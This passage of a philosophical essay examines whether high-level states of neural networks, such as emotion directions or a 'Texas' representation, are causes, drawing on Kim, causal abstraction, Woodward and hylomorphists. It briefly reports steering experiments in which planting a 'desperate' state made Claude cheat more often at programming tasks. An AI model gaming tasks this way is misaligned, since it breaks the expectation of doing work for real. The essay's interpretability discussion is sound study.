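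Lindsey warns that planting states puts a model in an unnatural situation, and that nobody yet knows how far the results apply to ordinary use. Planting a state too strongly produces garbled text. The unnatural situation is a problem for every experiment of this type, though less so for the one on desperation, because the researchers had also seen that state arise without being planted.

### When is a high-level description faithful?

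Each of these experiments tests one or two predictions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general standard. Suppose we have a detailed causal model L, such as a network with all its activations, and a simpler one H, such as an algorithm. We also need a way to translate states of L into states of H, and changes to L into changes to H. We can change L, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change first, apply it to H and run H. The algorithm is a faithful description if both routes always lead to the same place:

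translation of (L run with change *i*) = H run with (translation of *i*)

This must hold for every change the translation covers, so it is a much stricter test than checking whether the network and the algorithm give the same answers in ordinary use.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no if only one matches. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

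In a simplified version of their network, every object is a 0 or a 1. For the first pair, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the network computes two activations, max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are 0 if the pair matches, and exactly one is 1 if it doesn't. Two more activations do the same for the second pair. The network then adds the two activations for each pair and answers yes if the two sums are equal.

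| Run | First pair | Its activations | Second pair | Its activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |
| Ordinary | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| Changed | 0, 0 | 1, 0 (copied in) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| Changed | 0, 0 | 0, 1 (copied in) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no |

In the third run, both pairs of objects match, but someone has copied in the activations from a run where the first pair differed. The network answers no, and so does the algorithm if we set its first intermediate result to "different". The last run uses other copied activations that also stand for "different", and the answer is again no. It matters only whether one of the two activations is 1, not which one, and the algorithm's intermediate result records exactly that. List and Menzies treat Anna's thirst and her neurons in the same way.

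Individual activations in trained networks rarely match the steps of an algorithm so neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no set of individual activations corresponded to the algorithm's intermediate results. Researchers found those results only after rotating the axes of the activation space, so that they were looking at directions in the space instead of individual activations.

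### Can one find any algorithm in any network?

The usefulness of the standard depends on the translation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, every algorithm for a task faithfully describes every network that performs it. The proof's main assumptions, which are fairly mild, are that each layer's activations differ for every input, that suitable activations in each layer could produce any output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

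Roughly, this is true because a complicated enough translation can recover the input from the activations if they are different for every input. It can then compute the algorithm's answer and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. In that case, the translation performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. On the task with two pairs, they measured how often the algorithm correctly predicted the network's answer after a change. With a complicated translation, it did so over 80 per cent of the time for small networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then tested language models on a task about names. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to supply "Juana". The fit was perfect even for models with random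 weights. The translations must therefore have contained much of the solution themselves.

One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. As the largest of the language models learned the task about names, the fit under a simple translation improved roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas a complicated translation fitted almost perfectly from the start. But Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify preferring simple translations, and some small networks store information in ways that no rotation reveals.

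A better test is whether the translation still works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues fitted a complicated translation using one set of names, and it failed on another set. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and rely mostly on this kind of test. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm under a contrived translation, since the translation tells us how to control the network. But they think such a claim explains little unless it helps us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child who succeeds with shapes and faces really compares pairs the way the algorithm does, that child should also succeed with arrows.

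They add that good explanations depend on the goals and limitations of the people who use them. This doesn't make high-level states partly our own invention, as a hylomorphist might worry, because we choose which predictions to care about but not whether a translation fitted to one set of names will work for another. The emotion directions also do well outside the data used to find them. Sofroniew and colleagues obtained them from short stories, mostly by taking averages, yet the directions affected how often the model cheated at programming, a result the averaging could not have built in.

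### Changing the pattern means changing the activations

Experiments provide good evidence that some high-level states make a difference to what a network does, at least under a suitable description. On James Woodward's interventionist theory, a cause is roughly something we could change in order to change its effect, so these states count as causes. Kim would still ask whether they do anything that the activations do not.

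In the small network, the only way to set the intermediate result to "different" is to put in 1, 0 or 0, 1. The answer then follows by arithmetic that has no term for whether the pair matches. The same is true of the large models. Pushing Claude towards "desperate" means adding a specific list of numbers to its activations, and the next layer multiplies the new totals by its weights as it would any others. Every intervention on the pattern is also an intervention on whatever realises it, so the experiments cannot show that the pattern has an effect of its own.

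No experiment can change the pattern while holding the activations fixed, because the pattern supervenes on them, as Anna's thirst does on her brain. Some critics of Woodward conclude that his theory rules out higher-level causes, because a fair test of one possible cause has to hold the others fixed, including the physical base. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replies that exclusion arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to control for when one property supervenes on another. This seems reasonable, since testing whether a key's shape opens a lock doesn't require changing the shape while leaving every bit of metal where it is.

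Gebharter (2024) points out that the critics' argument also requires strict supervenience, meaning that there can be no higher-level difference without a lower-level one. Someone might loosen that relation for minds, but in a network it is strict by definition.

Woodward's reply protects the claim that desperation is a cause of the cheating. But it doesn't show that desperation adds anything to the activations, and Kim requires more of a cause than counterfactual dependence. Kim's argument is in one way more secure here than in Anna's case. We infer from the track record of physiology that her brain state is sufficient for the movement of her finger. A network's low-level causes are known, as Geiger and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction*, because the weights, the activations and the functions that combine them account for everything the model does. Someone could calculate the model's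 next word from these without using the concept of Texas.

But activations are also multiply realisable, since the same activations can exist as different electrical charges in different makes of chip. If the "Texas" state does nothing because the activations are sufficient, then by the same reasoning the activations do nothing, because the charges are sufficient. A critic therefore can't dismiss the high-level state and treat the activations as the real causes. Kim could avoid this result as he did for thirst, by identifying each activation with the charges that realise it on a given occasion, and the "Texas" state with an arrangement of those charges. The state would then be a cause of "Austin", but not a cause in addition to the charges.

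## Do causal pluralism and constraints extend to a trained network?

Identifying the "Texas" state with an arrangement of charges would make it a cause, but this would not satisfy hylomorphists, who want structure to add something. Jaworski's pluralism, Yates's geometry and Pinheiro da Silva's constraints are attempts to explain what structure adds, and none of them obviously requires the structured thing to be alive. If they can explain how Anna's thirst is a cause, they may also explain how a network's state is one.

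Writers who have applied Aristotle to AI reach different conclusions. Cox, in *Beyond 'Autocomplete on Steroids'*, argues that people who dismiss language models as autocomplete rely on a mechanistic picture of causation. Cox thinks formal and final causes better describe attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Hylomorphic Foundations of the Metaphysical Discontinuity Between Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjectivity*, uses hylomorphism to argue for a gap between AI and human beings. Jaworski, Yates and Pinheiro da Silva developed their replies to the exclusion argument with people, molecules and cells in mind. Applying those replies to a network extends them, and the three philosophers might not accept the results.

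### Two activations and their sum

A simple example is a network in which two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, feed a single output, max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 3). The output is the sum of the activations minus 3, or 0 if that result is negative. The network is small enough that one can check everything it does by hand.

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
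| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows reach a sum of 4 in different ways and give the same output, so the sum is multiply realisable. The sum is also a difference-maker, because any change to it changes the output, whereas changing the activations from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2 does not. Yet *h*₁ and *h*₂ together are enough to determine the output. In Kim's terms, the sum is E1, the pair of activations is B1, and the output is B2.

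The last two rows show that the activations together have an effect that neither has alone. A 3 or a 1 alone gives 0, but a 3 with a 1 gives 1. Kim could accept this, because having a first part at 3 and a second part at 1 is a micro-based property, and he allows such properties to have new powers.

The sum that resembles Anna's thirst is a property that the pair *h*₁ and *h*₂ already has before a digital chip adds them. When the chip adds them, it stores the result, and this stored result helps to cause the output. But the stored result is a later physical state with its own charges, so it belongs to the lower level as much as *h*₁ and *h*₂ do.

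### Could the sum rationalise the output?

Jaworski wrote on The Brains Blog that, given his pluralism, "there is no way of constructing an analogue of Kim's criticism". The small network is a good case in which to try constructing one.

Suppose the network is a spam filter. The first activation measures how suspicious an email's wording is, the second measures how suspicious its sender is, and any output above 0 sends the email to the spam folder. The sum then represents the total evidence against the email, so we can make sense of the output by saying that the email went to the spam folder because this evidence was strong enough. A pluralist might say that the sum rationalises the output, while the two activations trigger it.

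The same arithmetic could run in a small lift, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ count the passengers who got on at two floors and the output sounds an alarm if there are more than three. The sum would then represent a number of passengers, but the calculation would be the same. Given the activations, what the sum represents makes no difference to the output, just as the meaning of the soprano's note makes no difference to whether the glass shatters. The sum could rationalise the output only if its content mattered somewhere.

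In 1988 the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished a triggering cause, which sets a process off, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When a room gets cold, the fall in temperature triggers the heating, but the electrician who wired the thermostat is the reason it turns on the heating and not the lights. Dretske thought that learning can make a state's content a structuring cause. An animal comes to act on an internal state because of what that state has indicated in the past.

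A trained spam filter seems to meet this condition. Its output depends on the sum because, in the emails used for training, a high sum indicated spam. This is probably the best candidate for rationalising in a network, and it is more than a way of describing the network, because it depends on the network's history. But it explains why the sum leads to the output, whereas Kim asks what produced the output on this occasion. An engineer who had never seen an email could type in the same weights, and the copy would sort today's emails the same way without that history.

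Jaworski also requires an individual that does the organising. He told a reader of The Brains Blog that we think by "imposing an order on the way our parts manifest their powers". It is hard to find anything in the small network that imposes an order. The two activations do not adjust to each other, and the chip adds them in the same way whatever they represent. A larger network might contain an individual that coordinates its parts, but that depends on whether a network is a single thing. Jaworski could not rule networks out merely by calling their states physical, because he says where we draw the line between mental and physical depends on what we want to describe and explain.

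Even if a network met all these conditions, one could still construct an analogue of Kim's criticism. In Anna's case, Jaworski can insist that the coordination of her neurons is more than a relation between them, and nobody has a complete enough description of her brain to prove him wrong. But the sum is by definition a relation between *h*₁ and *h*₂, and anyone who knows both activations can calculate it. If the triggers are the two activations together, the sum has nothing left to organise. So pluralism gives us two good explanations of what the filter did, but we would need a further argument to show that there were two causes.

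### What would play the part of the angle?

Yates's reply looks more promising at first. The distances between his charges affect a particle only through an angle, just as *h*₁ and *h*₂ affect the output only through their sum. The sum also avoids the "causal redundancy baked in" that Yates, in *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation*, finds in properties defined by their causal roles. A state defined as whatever makes a model output "Austin" would have this redundancy, but a pair of activations has a sum of 4 just by meeting a mathematical specification, as three points form a triangle.

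But Yates's angle is in physical space, and the sum is not a spatial property. The chip can store *h*₁ and *h*₂ in neighbouring memory cells or at opposite ends of the memory, and moving them changes the distances and angles between the stored charges without changing the output. If the sum is a condition on how the charges' powers manifest, it must be a non-spatial one.

One candidate is the layout of the circuit that does the adding, which is geometrical and affects where charges go. In binary, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01, and 2 + 2 is 10 + 10. Both give 100, but the circuit has to carry a 1 twice in the first case and only once in the second. The electrons therefore behave differently in the two cases, and the layout explains why the results agree. But the layout is a feature of the chip rather than a state of the network, since it is the same when the activations are 1 and 1, and the same circuit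 may be adding numbers for an unrelated program a moment later.

An analogue chip would suit Yates better. Some chips represent numbers as electric currents and add them by letting the currents flow into one wire. If a switch on that wire responds only when the total current exceeds 3 units, then the total does physically what the sum does in the network. But currents in a wire add up as the masses of a table's parts do, and Kim never denied that a ten-kilogram table can move a scale. The two charges are a better example for Yates, because knowing that each field has a strength of 1 does not tell us the strength of the total, whereas currents of 3 and 1 flowing into one wire total 4.

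Yates admits that his account may not extend naturally beyond sciences such as chemistry, which classify things by their shape. But he sees no reason in principle why higher-level properties in neuroscience or psychology could not condition lower-level powers in some other way. Anyone applying his reply to a digital network would have to say what that other way is.

### Does training select a network's states?

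Pinheiro da Silva concludes that structure is a cause wherever it constrains what the parts do in ways that local interactions do not fully determine, and he would count the informational content of a mental state as such a cause. Training looks like a constraint of this kind, since any weights that give the right answers can persist in a network, just as any enzyme that cuts transfer RNAs quickly enough can persist in his bacteria.

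The small network illustrates this selection if it multiplies *h*₁ and *h*₂ by adjustable weights, initially 1.5 and 1, before adding them, and keeps the −3 fixed. For activations of 3 and 1, the output is 4.5 + 1 − 3, or 2.5, when it should be 1. A standard learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the error times the activation it multiplies. Here, subtracting a tenth of that product changes the weights to 1.05 and 0.85. The output for 3 and 1 is now correct, but for 1 and 3 it is 0.6, so the next step raises both weights a little. Alternating between the two examples brings both weights closer and closer to 1.

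Doubling *h*₁ throughout and halving its weight would change the numbers inside the network but not its outputs. Training would leave this version alone too, just as the bacteria survived with either enzyme. But every change to the weights follows from the current weights, the example and the learning rule, all of which the computer stores physically. Repeating the training from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order and the chip doing the arithmetic in the same way, will produce the same weights, so there are no open possibilities for the requirement to give right answers to settle.

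The network's architecture is a better example of a constraint. No choice of weights could make this network give a positive output for (3, 1) and for (1, 3) but 0 for (2, 2), because (2, 2) is halfway between the other two inputs and its weighted sum is therefore the average of theirs. No force is responsible for this limit. Amin, in *The Philosopher's Error*, argues that a whole can causally constrain its parts even though it consists of them. If so, it is coherent to say that the architecture constrains the activations. But a full description of the chip and its program already includes the architecture, just as a full description of the wire hoop includes the fact that its ends meet.

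Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, proposes that downward causation occurs when the parts of a system adjust their behaviour to their estimates of some property of the whole. This test does not require the lower level to leave anything undetermined. In one group of macaques, a monkey that expects to lose fights against another signals this to it in peaceful moments. Together, these signals form a rough consensus about who is powerful, and each monkey seems to estimate its own standing from them and behave accordingly. In the weak form of downward causation, only a few parts need to adjust, and their estimates can be wrong. In the strong form, nearly all the parts use the estimates and largely agree, and the property is stable and helps to predict what the system will do.

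When the small network calculates an output, *h*₁ and *h*₂ do not respond to their sum. But during training, both weights change in response to an error that depends on the whole calculation, which looks like at least the weak form. Flack also uses deep neural networks as an example. Kim could accept all of this account. It describes a kind of feedback that rocks and clouds lack, but it is compatible with materialism because the parts respond to the pattern and so do the causing themselves. Flack leaves open whether it fits stricter definitions of causation.

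### Does software move electrons?

George Ellis and Barbara Drossel, whose theory of wave function collapse Simpson relies on, make a much bolder claim about machines. In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019), they argue that programs are abstract but still control where electrons go. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) illustrates Ellis's idea with the escape key. Pressing it in Word sends electrons through the computer differently from pressing it in Photoshop. The key and the hardware are the same, so the program makes the difference.

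In Ellis and Drossel's account, a programmer writes an instruction such as "if the aircraft is too high, reduce engine power", and other programs translate it, through several intermediate languages, into a timed series of voltages. Each voltage acts on a transistor, which lets current through only if the voltage is above a threshold. The logical condition in the program thus becomes a physical condition on when current flows. The same program can run on many kinds of hardware, which Ellis and Drossel take as a sign that the higher level controls the lower one.

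They conclude that physics by itself is not causally complete. One of their reasons is that the voltage on a transistor changes with time, so the transistor's initial state does not settle what it will do later. They compare it to a pendulum whose length changes. This is correct for a single transistor, but the voltage usually comes from other transistors on the same chip. Likewise, if someone shortens a pendulum's string while it is swinging, we cannot predict its later motion from its starting position alone. Nobody thinks this reveals a gap in physics, because the prediction fails only by leaving out the hand that shortens the string.

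Ellis and Drossel also concede that once a program and all its data are in a computer's memory, each state of the computer fixes the later ones. This applies to a trained network with its weights and input loaded. They ask instead how the program got there. They argue that no law of physics necessarily produces Bubblesort, a simple method of sorting a list by swapping neighbouring items, and they mention that a neural network's weights depend on training examples that the computer did not contain at the start. But physical processes outside the computer were involved both in writing Bubblesort and in delivering the training examples. Kim's argument requires a sufficient physical cause at each earlier time, but does not require that cause to be inside the computer.

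A referee raised an obvious objection to Ellis and Drossel's view. Suppose your bank limits how much cash you can withdraw. The bank's computer stores the limit as a physical state of some memory device, so why not say that the memory device controls the cash machine? Ellis and Drossel accept that every abstract variable like this limit has a physical counterpart, but they answer that if you and the bank agreed on a different limit, different electrons would flow. However, the machine would keep enforcing the old limit until somebody changed the memory.

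In *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems*, Farnsworth (2025) distinguishes formal causation of the kind found in control systems, which expresses logical relations, from the physical process, in which forces act within limits set by physical patterns. On this view, a sum of 4 gives an output of 1 as a matter of logic, while charges in a certain pattern make the chip produce that output.

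In *George Ellis responds to my criticism of his argument for free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), the biologist Jerry Coyne follows the physicist Sean Carroll in saying that there is no evidence for top-down causation that bypasses physics, and that the laws of physics count against it. Ellis accepts that programs cannot act without physical realisation, so this objection is not decisive against him. The dispute returns to Kim's question of whether the pattern or its realiser is the cause.

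Ellis and Drossel have a stronger argument against microphysical closure. Physicists cannot derive a transistor's behaviour from the basic equation for its electrons and ions without adding assumptions about larger structures. They quote the physicist Anthony Leggett, who says that such derivations in solid-state physics "are almost all bogus". If this reflects how nature works, and not just what physicists can calculate, the smallest parts do not determine everything. But the added assumptions concern things like crystal structure and temperature, which are the same whether the transistor is running a spam filter or a game, so Kim can take voltages and transistors as his physical base.

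Hylomorphists think forms exist in matter, so they can point to the organisation stored in the chip and do not have to say that an abstract object moves electrons. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* (Ellis, 2023) moves towards this view by applying updated versions of Aristotle's four causes to organisms and computers. However, Ellis defines causes as difference-makers and sets aside whether the lower level uniquely determines what the higher level does. The sum in the small network is a cause by that definition, but List and Menzies could reach the same conclusion without Aristotle's four causes.

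### Thermostats and spreadsheets

Anyone can build the small network in a spreadsheet by typing =MAX(0, A1+B1-3) into a cell. If A1 and B1 are the hours someone worked in the morning and the afternoon, and overtime starts after three hours, the formula calculates the overtime. The sum of the hours is multiply realisable and makes a difference to the result, as in the network. If that is enough to make the sum a cause in its own right, spreadsheets have such causes too.

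Thermostats do this too. A thermostat responds to the temperature of the air, which many different molecular motions could realise, and changes those motions by turning on the heating. It even seems to meet Flack's weak condition, since one part of the system adjusts to an estimate of a property of the whole.

Some hylomorphists could accept this. Yates wants to protect the special sciences from exclusion, and that aim is compatible with engineers being right about thermostats as well. The result is a problem only for someone who hoped to infer a mind from causal efficacy. If a thermostat's states can be causes in their own right, then showing that Claude's "desperate" state is one would not show that Claude feels desperate, or that it has a mind at all. Nor would a lack of causal efficacy show that something has no mind. If Kim is right that a network's high-level states have no effects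 beyond those of its electrical charges, the same reasoning applies to Anna's thirst, and nobody would conclude that Anna has no mind.

Adding Dretske's condition about learning would exclude the spreadsheet, whose formula somebody typed in, and the ordinary thermostat, which an electrician wired. But trained spam filters meet the condition, as do thermostats that learn when a household likes to be warm, and most people would not say that these have reasons for what they do.

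Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) agree that configurations have causal powers of their own and can exert them as constraints, and they do not restrict this to organisms. In their view, organisms are distinguished instead by having constraints that depend on one another and together keep the system going. An enzyme, for instance, helps to maintain the cell that makes it, whereas the weights of a spam filter do not repair the chip that stores them or supply its electricity. This condition excludes thermostats, spreadsheets and today's networks, but only by making the argument depend on life again.

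## Does the reply depend on the unity of an organism?

Kim's argument is not limited to living things. Even the version that Jaworski answers on The Brains Blog, which concerns a person's intentional actions, has no premise that requires the person to be a living thing. So if the hylomorphic reply works only for organisms, the restriction must come from the reply itself. Jaworski, Koons and Simpson all treat living things as the clearest examples of wholes with powers of their own, but they introduce life at different points in their theories.

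### Which things organise their own materials?

Jaworski's restriction comes from his account of composition, on which materials make up a whole only when an individual configures them. Living things continuously configure their materials, which tables never do. In his chapter in Simpson and colleagues' edited volume, Jaworski writes that "strictly speaking there are no artifacts", only physical materials in various spatial arrangements. He says the same of mountains and planets. If he is right, there is no chip or robot for a high-level state to belong to.

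Jaworski believes in a whole when our theory of it does not reduce to a theory of its materials. He excludes tables because he thinks our theories of artifacts do reduce, not because tables are lifeless. Something lifeless could in principle pass that test. In the comments on *Hylomorphism and Emergence*, he describes two histories of the universe that his view allows. In one, there were only fundamental materials until life began. In the other, more and more complex individuals appeared by stages, perhaps starting with atoms or molecules. He has no strong opinion about which is true, but he hopes it is the second because he finds it more pleasing.

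Seager complains that Jaworski gives hardly any examples of individuals apart from organisms. Geologists explain a great deal by dividing the Earth into moving plates, so the Earth's structure matters to a science, yet Jaworski does not count the Earth as an individual. Presumably it lacks the right kind of unity, but Seager finds it hard to say what kind that is.

Van Inwagen, whose account of composition Jaworski adapts, thinks particles compose something only when their activity constitutes a life. He compares lives with flames and waves, which also keep themselves going. If someone lights seven candles from one taper, there seems to be no answer to whether one flame has spread or seven new flames have begun. Lives are better individuated than flames. They are also "jealous", meaning that the same particles cannot make up two lives at once, whereas the same water briefly belongs to two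 waves when they cross on a pond. Jaworski says hylomorphists can use most of this description for how living things configure their materials.

*Hylomorphism and Part-Whole Realism* (Jaworski 2019) traces the contrast with artifacts back to Aristotle. A table gets its shape from a carpenter, whereas a human being grows organs without anyone assembling them. For Aristotle, a natural thing has a source of change and stability within itself. But his natural things include earth, air, fire and water as well as plants and animals, because he thought that earth moves downwards and fire upwards by nature. So on his view, something can have an inner source of change without being alive.

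### Why a statue is not a substance

Koons holds that only substances have fundamental powers. He calls artifacts accidental unities, collections whose members are related without forming a substance. Aristotle illustrates form with the shape of a statue, and Koons thinks philosophers who take this example literally commit "the statue fallacy". Socrates is a substance, but "sitting Socrates" is not. It would begin to exist when he sat down and cease to exist when he stood up.

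Koons accepts few wholes, partly to avoid multiplying causes. If every arrangement of matter were an object, whenever a baseball broke a window, many objects made of the same matter would all have broken it. This is close to Kim's worry about overdetermination.

Organisms matter in Koons's theory because of his two conditions on parts. The first, that the parts sustain the whole, is fairly easy to meet. Even a candle flame meets it, since the flame exists now because of what the wax and the wick were doing a moment ago. Most things that fail to qualify as substances fail the second condition, that the parts get their powers from the whole and serve its natural ends. Yet Koons grants that a molecule of salt may be a substance, and his later theory adds inorganic bodies such as ice, none of which has a metabolism. He excludes the statue because he thinks its powers all come from its materials,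 rather than because it isn't alive.

Machines with moving parts are harder to exclude on that ground. Rooney (2023) quotes Eleonore Stump's book on Aquinas, which defines a thing as emergent if its powers are not simply the sum of the powers its constituents have individually, outside the configuration. Stump holds that artifacts fail this test. But no cog can keep time alone, and a clock's ability to keep time is not a sum of its cogs' abilities in the way that a table's mass is the sum of its parts' masses. If the test is to exclude clocks, the cogs' powers to act on one another must count towards the sum. A physicalist will then ask why the powers of an animal's molecules do not add up in the same way.

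Simpson thinks an organism differs from a heap of matter because it has a purpose of its own. He contrasts billiard balls bouncing around a table with builders putting up a house. The bouncing is just a series of collisions, but one cannot explain the order in which the builders work without mentioning the house. The process that sustains an organism must also be directed at an end, but that end has to come from the organism's own form, not from a builder. A machine would fail this condition because somebody else gave it its purpose.

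A rival account of natural purposes might favour networks. Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan hold, roughly, that the function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that led natural selection to favour them. Training is a little like this, since it favours weights that reduce the network's errors. Simpson rejects the account, partly because the first living thing had no ancestors for selection to work on. On this account, none of its parts had a function, so it would not have counted as alive. He also borrows a thought experiment from Alexander Pruss, in which aliens rescue every organism at the moment of death and take it to another universe, where it reproduces as much as it can. Natural selection would then have nothing to favour, but the organisms' hearts would surely still be for pumping blood. Simpson concludes that functions come from the powers that belong to an organism's nature.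 If so, training cannot give a network natural ends.

### Forms for flowers and forks

Other hylomorphists accept artifacts. Kit Fine says a bunch of flowers consists of the flowers (its matter) and a relation between them (its form). For things that change their parts, he adds a principle that determines which parts the thing has at each moment. He puts almost no limit on these relations and principles, so he believes in a huge number of objects. Some philosophers hold that any scattered bits of matter make up an object, but Jaworski quotes Fine's remark that the objects they accept "represent a mere fraction of what there is".

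Mark Johnston says that for a thing to exist is for its parts to stand in a certain relation, such as the bond between a hydrogen ion and a chlorine ion in hydrochloric acid. According to Simpson, he even allows a whole made of your glasses and Pluto. Kathrin Koslicki is stricter. She treats a thing's form as literally a part of it that sets requirements for the material parts, and she thinks a given collection of materials makes up at most one object. Skrzypek notes that she and several other philosophers understand form as the organisation of a thing's matter. Simon Evnine, who has his own hylomorphic theory of artifacts, observes that hylomorphists of this sort tend to give artifacts and organisms the same status.

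Any of these philosophers could find a form for a trained network, but it is less clear that the form would help against Kim. Johnston characterizes an object as some parts in a relation R. Kim characterizes a micro-based property in the same way, and he accepts that such properties have new powers. So Johnston could say that a network is a real object with real effects, and Kim could agree and still ask what the "Texas" state adds to the charges in their arrangement.

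Having more objects may even make the exclusion problem worse. Eli Hirsch imagined an "incar", an object that exists only while a car is in a garage. Koons objects that Fine's theory would include incars. If a car then hits the back wall of a garage, so does an incar, and one dent has two causes. Fine could answer that the car and the incar do not act independently, but philosophers who don't believe in forms say the same about thirst and neurons.

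Koslicki's forms look more useful, because many arrangements of matter can meet the same requirements, just as many sequences of amino acids can give haemoglobin its shape. List and Menzies might therefore count such a form as a difference-maker. But Koslicki's theory, as Simpson describes it, is neutral about whether there are fundamental powers. To answer Kim, she would need to add a theory of causation, and her answer would depend mostly on that theory. Simpson does not criticise her or the others for this, since they are mainly trying to explain what objects are. But it is a problem for a hylomorphist who cares about networks, because the theories that readily give a network a form don't give that form any power beyond that of the network's arranged parts, and the theories on which forms have such power exclude artifacts.

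Marmodoro's theory is an exception of a kind. It makes a substance's unity depend on scientists' concepts, so Simpson thinks it blurs the line between substances and artifacts, and a network could be a subject as easily as a cat could. But this would give the network no new power, just as it gives Anna none.

### Which thing would the network be?

Anna is an obvious candidate for a whole, but it is unclear what the whole would be for a language model that thousands of people are using.

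The weights seem most like a form, since they make the model the one it is. But thousands of chips may hold the same weights, and a copy on a disk does nothing. A structure in Jaworski's sense is always active, so an idle file does not have one.

A chip is at least a single physical object, but it draws its electricity from outside, keeps nearly all of its original atoms, and cannot repair a broken transistor. It may also hold only a fraction of a large model and run a different model an hour later.

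The running process comes closest to a life. Each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the process continues partly because of what it has just done. But it does not keep its parts in existence, because the transistors would last at least as long if it stopped. It also fits van Inwagen's other marks of a life poorly. When a company starts the same model on seven servers, it is unclear, as with the candles, whether one thing has spread or seven have begun. Servers also handle many conversations together, fetching each weight from memory once for all of them. That event belongs to many conversations, like the water where two waves cross. Under Koons's similar "No Two Masters" principle, nothing can be wholly the instrument of two unrelated things, though a cell can serve both a heart and a person because the heart itself serves the person.

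A data centre persists through changes in its materials, as Alice does, and its cooling system protects its chips. But technicians replace the broken parts and a power station supplies the energy, so the data centre, like the fountain, depends on something outside it for its upkeep. If we count the technicians as parts, the data centre can't be a substance, because people are substances and Koons does not allow one substance to be part of another. Even if a data centre were a genuine whole, it would not be the network, because it runs many programs.

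One could leave open whether the network is a true whole and look for its effects on its parts. If researchers replace "Texas" with "California", different voltages reach the transistors and different currents flow. In that sense, the transistors behave differently because of what the network represents. But each transistor has the same causal powers as before. If an engineer recorded the voltages on one transistor and later applied them to it on a workbench, it would switch on and off in the same pattern, with no network there to represent anything.

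This looks like strong evidence that the transistor does not get its power from the network, but a similar test gives a similar result for brains. Neuroscientists keep slices of brain tissue alive in a dish and pass small currents into single neurons, which fire much as one would expect them to in an animal. Koons could say, as he does about electrons, that the neuron has a different power in the dish, which only resembles the one it had in the animal. If that answer is acceptable for neurons, it seems acceptable for transistors too.

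A working chip is also warm, so if contextual collapse is right, Simpson may have to accept that the chip, or each piece of silicon and copper in it, is a whole with top-down powers. But an idle chip would have the same powers if someone warmed it in an oven, so those powers don't help make the working chip's "Texas" state a cause.

### What does staying alive explain?

Even if networks fail these tests because they do not maintain themselves, their states could still be causes. Doctors sometimes keep a patient awake while a machine pumps the patient's blood and adds oxygen to it. If Anna were that patient and asked for water, she would be asking because she was thirsty, even though the machine was doing much of the work of keeping her alive. A hylomorphist can answer that most of her cells still maintain themselves and the machine is only helping. But if thirst got its influence from self-maintenance,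 we would expect it to have less influence as machines took over more of the work, and there is no reason to think that it does.

Self-maintenance is not enough for mental causation either. Bacteria maintain themselves without wanting anything, and so does Anna under a general anaesthetic.

A better defence of the restriction is that self-maintenance matters at an earlier stage, because it shows that there is one thing there to have powers. Jaworski reports an argument of this kind from Aristotle. An animal's body contains earth, which tends to fall, and fire, which tends to rise, so the animal would break apart unless something regulated them. Aristotle concludes that the animal's form does this. The chemistry is out of date, but we can still ask what holds a body together, since Anna's molecules would also disperse if her body stopped working.

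An account of how Anna maintains herself explains why she still exists at noon, but not why her thirst moves her finger. To explain that, Jaworski needs reasons to be irreducible causes, and Koons needs the parts of a body to get their powers from the whole. Neither claim follows from the fact that Anna maintains herself, so Kim can accept that she does and still reject both.

One could try to connect the two through needs. Anna will die without water, so a lack of water is bad for her, and this may be why thirst gives her a reason to drink. Nothing is good or bad for a spam filter in this way. This account of thirst is plausible, but it covers only some of our thoughts. Anna might say "Austin" because she believes that Austin is the capital of Texas, and this belief does nothing to keep her alive. If the belief is still a cause of what she says, something other than self-maintenance must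 make it one.

### A robot that repairs itself

Suppose engineers build a robot that charges itself from solar panels, makes its own spare parts, and copies its weights to a new chip before the old one fails. After ten years, it has none of its original parts. Whenever its battery runs low, its network enters a "low battery" state, and it walks back to the panels. A second robot has the same circuits, weights and panels, but technicians replace its worn parts.

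The first robot has its engine inside it, as an animal does. But if engineers could explain everything it did from its circuits, Jaworski would have to say that the robot, like a table, does not strictly exist, so self-repair is not enough to make something an individual on his view. If they could not, the robot might count as an individual, but so might the second robot, because the same kind of network controls its behaviour.

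Simpson could object that the first robot's goal of staying charged came from its designers. But he criticised Neander and Millikan for making a heart's function depend on its past, so it is difficult for him to rely on the robot's history. Suppose that an exact copy of the robot came together by chance. If the copy had natural ends, the original presumably would as well, since the two are exactly alike. If the copy had no natural ends, the original's lack of them would not be due to its designers. Koons, who denies supervenience, could say that the two robots differ in form although they are physically identical. In that case, no examination of a robot could show whether it had a form.

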